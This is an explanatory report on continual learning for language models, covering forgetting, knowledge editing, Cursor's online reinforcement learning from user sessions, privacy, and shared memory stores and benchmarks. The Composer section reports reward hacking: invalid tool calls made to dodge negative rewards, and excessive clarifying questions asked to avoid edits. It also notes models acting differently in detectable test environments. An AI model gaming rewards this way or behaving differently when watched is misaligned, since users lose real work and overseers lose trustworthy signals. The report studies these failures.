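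The model with sparse memory also forgot much less when it learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. However, the models were small, and the large percentage losses were from a low starting point. Those without a memory layer scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions even when training had barely changed them.

A developer also needs a model with a memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to an existing model with half a billion weights and report that it learned new facts with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in a database is the natural solution today, but they hope sparse updates will eventually help agents improve at work such as programming, where it is harder to look up the right lesson. They have not tested this.

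### Putting a single fact into the weights

*Knowledge editing* methods change a fact by calculating new weights directly. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. It turns a list of numbers that represents a subject, k, into a list Wk that represents something about that subject. To make the matrix return a new list v instead, the edit adds a rank-1 matrix, like the smallest kind of adapter. In a simplified form,

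W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. The new matrix turns k into v exactly, but it also affects other subjects. If k is (1, 0) and another subject's list is (0.2, 1), a fifth of the change leaks into that subject. ROME's full formula reduces the leak by allowing for the lists that the model usually handles, but many edits can still add up to noticeable damage.

Even a successful edit may not carry over to related questions. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then could not correctly answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, although models can usually make the same inference when the sentence is in their context.

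In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model learns from a short text. They used 200 encyclopedia passages that Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, could understand when they were in its context. They then fine-tuned an adapter on the passages and asked the model questions about them without showing the text.

The SEAL method has the model write its own training notes, usually a list of things that follow from the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to the best answers after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

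| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | All 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own notes, without SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Notes written with SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Adding notes that restated the passage or drew conclusions from it helped much more. A developer who wants to put one day's lesson into the weights may therefore have to write it out in several ways first.

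SEAL needs a lot of compute, because testing one set of notes means fine-tuning the model and questioning it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of reinforcement learning requires 750 of these tests, or about six hours on two GPUs, and every passage needs questions with correct answers. SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each proposed update for forgetting and rejects or weakens the harmful ones.

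### Training an agent in stages

Skills interfere with one another, as facts do. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights, on four subjects in turn: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and following precise instructions. All four stages used reinforcement learning, and the search and service stages began with fine-tuning on successful examples. The table gives the score, out of 100, on one test for each subject.

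| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Service training cut the mathematics score by about three quarters and the search score by about two thirds. Mathematics training, however, had improved search before any search training began. The last stage had no search tasks, yet it raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5, so service training can't have erased the search skill completely.

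Wang and colleagues also compared, token by token, how later versions of the model would continue solutions it had written after the mathematics stage. By the end of training, the most likely next token had changed at only about 2 per cent of positions, mostly where the mathematics model had been unsure. The score still fell from 25.8 to 10.2, perhaps because a solution can depend on a few uncertain choices.

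The researchers then tried several ways to recover the lost skills. One was distillation, with the saved version from each stage as the teacher for its own subject. Another was to train a separate expert on each subject, collect about 560,000 successful attempts from the four experts, and fine-tune the staged model on all of them, which was the closest the experiment came to joint training. A third was merging, which averaged the saved versions from the four stages.

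| Method | Mathematics | Search | Service | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in stages only | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Stages, then distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Stages, then fine-tuning on pooled attempts | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four stages | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| One shared model with an adapter for each subject | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
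| A separate expert for each subject | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

Distillation recovered most of the lost skills and did little harm to the others. Pooled fine-tuning did well in mathematics and search but badly damaged instruction-following. Pooled fine-tuning from the base model instead scored only 5.9 to 10.1 in service, so training on everything together did not solve the problem by itself. The merging figures are uncertain. In a separate set of merges, an equal-weight merge of the four trained models scored only 10.3 in search and 3.6 in service.

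Wang and colleagues got the best overall result with their own method. They fine-tuned one model on the pooled attempts, froze it, and then used reinforcement learning to train a separate adapter for each subject. The system chooses an adapter based on the agent's surroundings, such as the available tools. The researchers tested only one model and one order of subjects, and they did not test tasks that need two adapters at once.

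### Whether forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He expects the cure to come from the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design, which also gives every weight its own step size and learns these sizes from experience. In the earlier two-weight example, a step size of 0.01 for the disputed weight and 0.1 for the other would raise A's error by 0.005 instead of 0.05, while B's error would still fall by 0.1025 instead of 0.125.

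The evidence for this optimism is mostly about plasticity. Dohare and colleagues mainly measured how well a network learned its current task, so their results don't show that it would remember old ones. Sutton also doesn't expect larger versions of today's chatbots to solve the problem. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises Sutton's position that language models cannot learn on the job and that continual learning will need a new architecture.

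Infinite Faculty gives a different reason for optimism, which does apply to today's models. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, and this would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The essay also cites experiments in which wider networks forgot less, partly because the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular. When gradients are nearly perpendicular, their dot product g_A · g_B is near zero, so a step on one task barely affects the other.

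Some of the forgetting that researchers measure may also be easy to reverse. According to Hou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that part of the decline is a loss of fit to the old task, while the underlying knowledge survives. Freezing the lower layers of the network prevented most of it. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. In ACLArena, fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did.

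But other experiments in the same survey showed substantial losses. When Luo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned language models on new instructions, the models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension declined. The decline was worse in larger models, at least between one and seven billion weights, the opposite of the result for the wider networks. In another test, TRACE, training on a series of tasks also weakened instruction-following and safety.

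These results suggest that developers can limit forgetting when they choose the data in advance and can repair the model afterwards. None of the experiments shows a large model learning from a long series of lessons without losing something, so the claim that forgetting is "totally curable" is still a prediction. Infinite Faculty also argues that preventing forgetting would not be enough. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models do not reliably use what they have learned to learn a new field faster.

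### When a lesson can go to every copy

After training, a company can send the new weights to every copy of a model in minutes, along with any damage the training did. If a company had replaced its copies of the ACLArena model from the end of the search stage with the version from the service stage, each copy's service score would have risen from 2 to 34, but its mathematics score would have fallen by three quarters.

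The company would therefore have to test how each lesson affects everything else the model does before releasing it. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single fixed model, so they work poorly for one that keeps changing. If the company can't safely write a lesson into the weights, it can keep the lesson in a note outside them. The model's other skills then stay as they were whenever an instance doesn't load the note.

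## Updating a deployed model from its users' sessions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, is the clearest documented case of a company updating a model's weights from its users' sessions. It turns users' reactions into training rewards and releases the new version within hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

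### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025, the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Cursor trained the model to make fewer of them. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

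0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher average reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

The training method is a *policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely after a good reward and less likely after a bad one:

∇J = average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

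J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action and R is the reward for that action. π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change to the weights that would make that action more likely. The reward sets the size and direction of the change.

The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. After one update, the stored reactions are to the actions of an older version. IMPALA corrected for this by reweighting old experience. Cursor instead sends the new version to users and collects fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per update.

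The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The model seems to have learned mainly to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's model for agents that edit files and run commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers, which is one reason to train on real sessions. Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and behave differently in it than it does with users.

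In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains the model on real sessions:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
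5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor used the method on Composer 1.5 and reported three changes from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
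| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. It has enough users to detect such small changes. If half of the old version's edits stayed in the code, and the 2.28 per cent is a relative change, about 30,000 edits from each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. But the first two measures are user reactions, which the model also trained on, so they are weak evidence of code quality. For example, an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed its bug.

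Learning from users is only part of how Composer improved. Cursor credits the gains in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### Why one session hardly counts

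Jackson and colleagues say that the loop needs large batches because its signal is noisy even when the data is fresh. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 26 per cent of the time. Tab's simplified reward is 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection, so showing the suggestion earns 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. An average over 100 reactions has a typical error of 0.044, more than four times the average reward. It takes about 7,700 reactions to reduce the typical error to 0.005, half the average reward. An agent's rewards are probably harder to interpret, because a user may delete a good edit after changing plans.

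Large batches also dilute what a single instance learns, just as averaging gradients dilutes a rare fact. If a session averages 100,000 tokens and an update uses a billion, the update draws on 10,000 sessions. Only one would come from the instance that learned to restart the server before running the tests. The model can still learn habits that help many users, such as running the tests before reporting that a task is finished.

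A user's choice to accept or reject a suggestion carries at most one bit of information. Tab's 400 million daily requests could therefore supply at most 400 million bits a day, or about 4,600 a second, which is around 120 times the information rate of speech that Coupé and colleagues measured. The true figure is lower because many requests produce no suggestion.

A user's written reply can give a model more information to learn from. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's original answer with the one it would have given after reading the user's next message, then trains the model towards the second answer. Training on real conversations from a public collection improved instruction-following without harming other abilities. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5. For example, if the model called a tool that did not exist,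 the training program inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to act as it would with the reminder.

Replies can be hard to generalise from, however. A user who writes "use tabs, not spaces" may want that for one file, one project or everything they write. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can call for several changes that apply in different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

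### Two rewards that taught the wrong habit

Models trained with reinforcement learning often find ways to earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a program that reads a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. This can happen even if invalid calls receive no reward at all. Suppose the model either makes a real attempt or sends an invalid call. On a hard task, most real attempts fail, so training makes them less likely and invalid calls therefore become more likely. Tab learned to withhold poor suggestions for much the same reason, but Cursor intended that. Cursor fixed Composer's problem by counting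 invalid calls as negative examples.

The other failure came from a part of the reward that depended on the model's edits. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of responses with edits, which would otherwise have fallen steeply.

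An error of this kind reaches every user of the new version. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so an error in one request in a thousand would affect about 33,000 requests before the next version was ready. Fast updates also let the company correct an error quickly once it has found it.

### When users thank the agent for failing

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain when a model cheats, and each complaint helps the company improve the training. The researchers add that this holds only if the reward captures what users actually want.

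*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when it does not. The experiments used language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, each working on 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. Each night the model trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp compared several judges over 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

One judge, a separate small model that read the user's reaction, mistook polite thanks for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of a judge that had access to the true outcomes. Their performance then declined because there were too few lessons, although the lessons were still accurate. By day 60 the models were doing no better than models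 that had judged their own work.

The same judge did worse in a customer-service test, where customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. It read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs in a simulated shop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with worse results. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

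Kongsilp's models were tiny, his users were simulated and no run pooled the experience of several users. Pooling would not have removed this problem, though, because a larger batch averages out random errors but not errors that users share. Suppose users thank an agent 60 per cent of the time when it wrongly reports success, and 30 per cent of the time when it admits failure. Averaging over a hundred million users would still favour the false report.

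Cursor's users are in a better position than those customers because they can run the code. The company can also see much of what happens next, since the work takes place in its editor. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that training servers usually cannot access the environments where people use a model, and that real use rarely supplies a numerical reward. Even in a code editor, a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

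### Whose sessions the model learns from

Training on real sessions means training on other people's code. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, the company may train its models on their code, prompts and editing actions. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, found the same terms in September 2026, after Cursor's sale to SpaceX.

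A post on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes the company as saying that more than half of its users have Privacy Mode on. The model therefore learns from a minority of users, who may not be typical. If firms with valuable code are the most likely to use Privacy Mode, their programmers influence the model least.

A setting that controls training may not control what a company collects. In July 2026 a researcher tested Grok Build, which was then SpaceXAI's own coding tool and separate from Cursor. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that the tool uploaded whole code repositories with their full history, including a file the agent had been told not to open, even with the "Improve the model" setting turned off. The test showed that the company received and stored the code, but not that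 anyone trained a model on it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI later deleted customer data.

Combining companies raises a similar question about what data is used for training. Cursor engineers found a potential problem while developing an agent for SpaceX, and staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation alone doesn't show that it had.

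Zed (2026), another code editor, trains on a conversation only if the user opts in by rating a response. Anthropic began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, despite agreements with several companies to retain nothing. Axios reports that the stated purpose was safety work, which is different from training. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models only every few months.

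Even when users consent to training, one customer's information could reach another through the weights. If training rewards an answer that contains a company's internal code, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce that code in other sessions. One session would rarely matter in a large batch, but a company with thousands of programmers working on the same code could supply many similar ones. Differential privacy, which Google uses for its keyboard models, would limit this, but it would also prevent the model from learning anything found only in one customer's sessions.

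Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A separate version could learn a company's conventions without passing them to competitors, but it would have far fewer user reactions to learn from.

### Testing a model that changes every few hours

A loop that runs every five hours could produce about 1,750 versions a year. If a test had 1,600 tasks that cost $1 each, testing every version would cost about $2.8 million a year, which a large company could afford. The harder problem is detecting small declines that add up over many updates. Suppose each update lowers the success rate on some skill by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 50 per cent. Engineers would need nearly four million tasks per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such decline. After 50 updates, or about ten days, the rate would be down by five points, and 1,600 tasks per version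 would be enough to detect the drop. Engineers therefore need to compare each new version with a much older one as well as with its predecessor.

Some tests cannot fit into five hours, such as those in which experts spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. A company could run these every few months, but it would have to assume that nothing important had changed in between. That assumption is risky because fine-tuning on a series of tasks can weaken a model's safety training, as it did in the TRACE experiment.

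A technology lawyer makes a broader version of this argument in Mint, an Indian newspaper. Tests before release show only what a model could do on the day of the test. Regulators also use a model's size, or the computation used to train it, as a rough guide to its abilities. A small model that keeps learning could become more capable than its test results, size or training computation suggested. The column's example is the SEAL method, which enabled a model with one billion weights to solve more than 70 per cent of a set of puzzles, none of which it could solve before. The gain is large but comes from one narrow test, so it is weak evidence that a small model could become dangerous in general.

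The lawyer proposes requiring developers to build safeguards that survive further training, and holding whoever deploys a model that keeps learning strictly liable for the harm it does. He compares this to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter. The comparison fits a law firm that trains its own copy on its own documents, but not Cursor's customers, because Cursor chooses the reward, changes the weights and decides when to release the new version.

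## Sharing written memories and skills between instances

Cursor's training loop needs a large batch of sessions to change its model's habits, so it can barely pass on something only one instance has learned. A written note, such as the one about restarting the server, can do this easily. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that test agents in a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI shared findings on a message board that nobody had planned. Philip and colleagues, who work at Meta, wanted to make such sharing deliberate, so they built a *shared memory store*, a collection of notes or records outside the weights that many instances can read and add to.

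### Writing a note and finding it again

A memory store needs two operations. Before a task, a program reads from the store:

z = read(S, x)

where S is the content of the store, x is the new task and z is the text that the program adds to the instance's context. After the task, the program updates the store:

S_new = update(S, τ)

where τ is the record of the session, including the request, the agent's actions, the output of its tools and any feedback. Philip and colleagues' program does this by intercepting the agent's prompt, so a company can add the store without rebuilding its agents.

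To write a note, a language model usually reads the record and extracts a short lesson. A well-designed system checks the lesson before saving it, because an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a single session. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that proposes a change to an agent's stored state, evaluates the change, and only then commits it.

An instance can read a small store of notes in full, but it needs an index to search a large one. One common method uses an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose a new request becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the store has one note at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.96 for the first note and 0.6 for the second, so the program retrieves the first. Real lists are much longer, and programs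 often retrieve several notes at once. The score measures only how similar two texts are, so a program can retrieve a note from a similar task that needed the opposite advice.

### What the store holds

The simplest store keeps raw histories, the complete records of earlier sessions. They leave nothing out, but they are long, and an instance has to work out the lessons again each time it reads them.

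Other systems store only the lessons. *ReasoningBank* (2025) distils general strategies from successes and failures. In Philip and colleagues' version, the model itself judges whether an attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons. For each new request, the program retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier request. Mem0 instead stores separate facts, and revises or deletes them as new ones come in.

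ACE (agentic context engineering) keeps a single *playbook*, a list of short rules with scores, and changes it through small edits, which are meant to prevent the loss of detail that repeated full rewrites can cause. If each full rewrite lost 5 per cent of the details, only about 36 per cent would remain after 20.

A *skill file* contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code that the agent can run. Anthropic introduced its version in October 2025. Each skill has a name and a short description, and the agent loads the full instructions only when a task requires them. Suppose a company has 100 skills, each with a 100-token description and 5,000 tokens of instructions. Loading everything would use about 510,000 tokens of context, while loading all the descriptions and the instructions for one skill would use about 15,000.

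Coding tools let a team share written instructions along with its code. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md in the project folder, OpenAI's Codex reads one called AGENTS.md, and Cursor has project rules. If one programmer adds a line about the server, colleagues' agents will read it once they have the latest version of the project. Since December 2025, Anthropic has also let administrators give a skill to everyone in an organisation. A person usually decides what the team's agents will read, which is slower than an automatic store but gives someone a chance to catch mistakes.

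### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) separates learning from ability by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. Its 301 problems cover six domains: repairing software, monitoring radio signals, forecasting patient survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales.

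The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about products whose columns have obscure names, and one product group stores prices in cents while the others use dollars. A correct answer scores

1 − (queries used / 15)

so an agent that remembers the columns scores higher. After question 20 the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

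The researchers calculate the *normalised gain* from the average score with experience, r_with, the average without it, r_without, and the highest possible score, r_max:

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Suppose an agent needs nine queries per question without its history and three with it. Its scores are 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, so it gains 0.4 out of a possible 0.6, or 67 per cent.

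No system came close to that average over the six domains. The table gives results for seven of the twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
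| Notes the model keeps for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes the model keeps for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system kept the full history and achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Comparisons are fairest between systems that use the same model. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history and improved less than half as much.

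Mem0 did as well as the full history, so the result is not evidence against every memory system. The margins of error are wide, at 5.9 points for Mem0 and 9.1 for the full history with GPT-5.4. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives different figures, with Mem0 at 22.4 per cent and the full history at 18.9. GPT-5.4's own notes score 15.6 per cent there, twice the figure in the paper, while ACE is still near the bottom at 7.7.

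Summaries can lose details that matter later. In the radio task, an agent reports which parts of the spectrum are in use, including those used by transmitters that are currently silent. A transmitter that appeared in two of the last six scans belongs in the report even if the current scan doesn't show it. A note listing only the active transmitters would omit it, but the raw scans would still contain it.

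The benchmark favours raw histories in one respect, because its longest series has only 120 problems. A company's agents could produce that much history in an hour. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer.

### Notes that were wrong or went out of date

Newer models have not closed the gap. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark in October with three later models. The table gives the normalised gain for several methods, including their own, ReHarness.

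| What the agent reads | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 19.1% | 29.9% | 23.4% |
| The five most similar histories | 16.5% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 7.3% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| ACE | 4.2% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| ReHarness | 21.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

Like ReasoningBank, ReHarness stores lessons, but it also corrects them. Suppose an agent sorts some numbers from largest to smallest and saves the lesson "put larger numbers first". The next request has similar numbers, so the program retrieves that lesson, but this request asks for the smallest first and the agent gets the order wrong. Most systems would save a new lesson and keep the misleading one. ReHarness reopens the record behind the old lesson and limits the lesson to requests for descending order.

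The researchers found the same kind of error in the benchmark. In the radio task, one lesson advised the agent to report plausible extra channels in the silent parts of the spectrum. In a later session, the agent followed this advice, reported transmitters that did not exist and scored lower. After the correction, agents prioritized the signals they had confirmed.

A lesson can also be right at first and become wrong. In the database task, the agent learned from early questions that prices were in a column called "prc". The database then gained a second column, "prc_v2", with updated prices, but the old column remained and still returned plausible numbers. An agent that had read the old lesson checked only "prc" and got the answer wrong. ReHarness changed the lesson to an instruction to check every column that might contain a price, and a later session found the right answer in two queries.

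With Opus 4.8, these corrections raised the gain from 14.4 to 21.7 per cent. They helped little in poker, where the result of a single hand is weak evidence about the lesson behind it because a good decision can lose money and a bad one can win it.

ReHarness's lead over the full history on this benchmark is small, and with Gemini it disappears. It did better on two other benchmarks, and its average gain over all three was 24.0 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for the full history. Xiao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the designers of those methods might have got better results from them.

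One run of the benchmark with Opus 4.8 cost about $254 with ReHarness, $314 with the full history and $85 with the five most similar histories. A company could reasonably choose the five similar histories, which achieved three quarters of ReHarness's gain for a third of the price.

*SCLATE* (2026) is more favourable to memory systems. It compared ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models, and every memory system beat the same software without memory. However, no memory system was best for every model, and added memory systems did not reliably beat the memory already built into the software.

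### One store for everything, or many

The benchmark gives each domain its own history, but a company's agents do many kinds of work. Philip and colleagues mixed its 301 problems at random with 97 customer-service conversations for a simulated bank, keeping the original order within each kind of task. They did not tell the agents which kind each task was. Their program kept earlier records in a history of up to 100,000 tokens and dropped the oldest records when the history was full.

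The experiment compared four arrangements. In the first, agents had no memory, and in the second, all tasks shared one history. In the third, a *router*, a language model that reads each new problem, chose an existing history for it or started a new one. In the fourth, the router also chose how to record the experience in each memory store. Its options were raw histories, ReasoningBank and three statistical programs, such as one that estimates growth rates from past sales.

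For the six original tasks in the table, 0 is GPT-5.4's score without memory and 1 is the highest possible score. The bank's tasks have their own scale from 0 to 1, and all seven kinds of task count equally.

| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate stores of several types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
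| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

Pooling everything in one history barely helped, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no memory. Most of the improvement came from keeping a separate history for each kind of task. Irrelevant records may have distracted the models, but the length limit probably also mattered, because all seven kinds of task shared 100,000 tokens in the single history, while each separate history had its own 100,000.

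Choosing the store type added between 0.002 and 0.076. It helped every model on the bank's customer conversations, where the router usually chose ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's short lessons may suit this work because agents follow the same procedures in many conversations. The advantage on the other tasks could be smaller outside this benchmark, because the researchers selected the five store types while developing their system on it.

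Separate stores also cost 65 to 72 per cent less than the single history, because each agent had less to read. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a run cost $456 with one history and $126 with separate stores of several types. A run without memory was still cheaper, at $89.

The router sometimes grouped unrelated work together and sometimes split up related work. Gemini put two unrelated software projects in one store in three of its five runs. In one run, Opus 4.7 spread the 97 bank conversations across 86 stores, so almost nothing learned in one conversation could be used in another. When the researchers assigned the stores themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 improved by no more than 0.014, but the other two models improved by about 0.07.

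### Whether to keep experience in the context or in the weights

A company could also train a model on its agents' experience instead of storing that experience as text. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one software project, organising files through an app, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing faulty database queries.

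The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task. The researchers scored these before the agent could learn from them, so the score measured only what it had learned from earlier tasks. The agent could then keep its experience in two ways. The context method saved one successful attempt per task as a raw record until the history was full. The weights method used reinforcement learning to train an adapter, which made the agent more likely to repeat actions from attempts that scored above the average of the 16. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

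| Where the agent kept its experience | Software | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

On average, context helped much more than training. Three other rules for choosing which records to keep also beat training alone, with averages from 43.5 to 47.9. A second training method, in which the model learned to imitate the answers it gives when it has extra information in its context, scored 27.1, worse than no learning. Training did about as well as context in the database setting, which had the most tasks (44), so it might catch up over a longer series. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that longer series or other models could change the results.

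Records of the agents' actions show why context helped. Agents that could read earlier attempts looked up much less about the software, the instructions for the apps and the layout of the laboratory, because the earlier attempts already contained that information. But they also skipped checks that the current task needed. In the last database task of one series, all 16 attempts submitted a query without running it first.

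Combining training with context restored some of these checks. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people and request each roommate's share. In one attempt with context alone, it requested $31.25 from each of the three roommates and finished without checking. In an attempt with both methods, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back the requests before finishing. All 16 attempts with both methods succeeded, compared with 10 with context alone.

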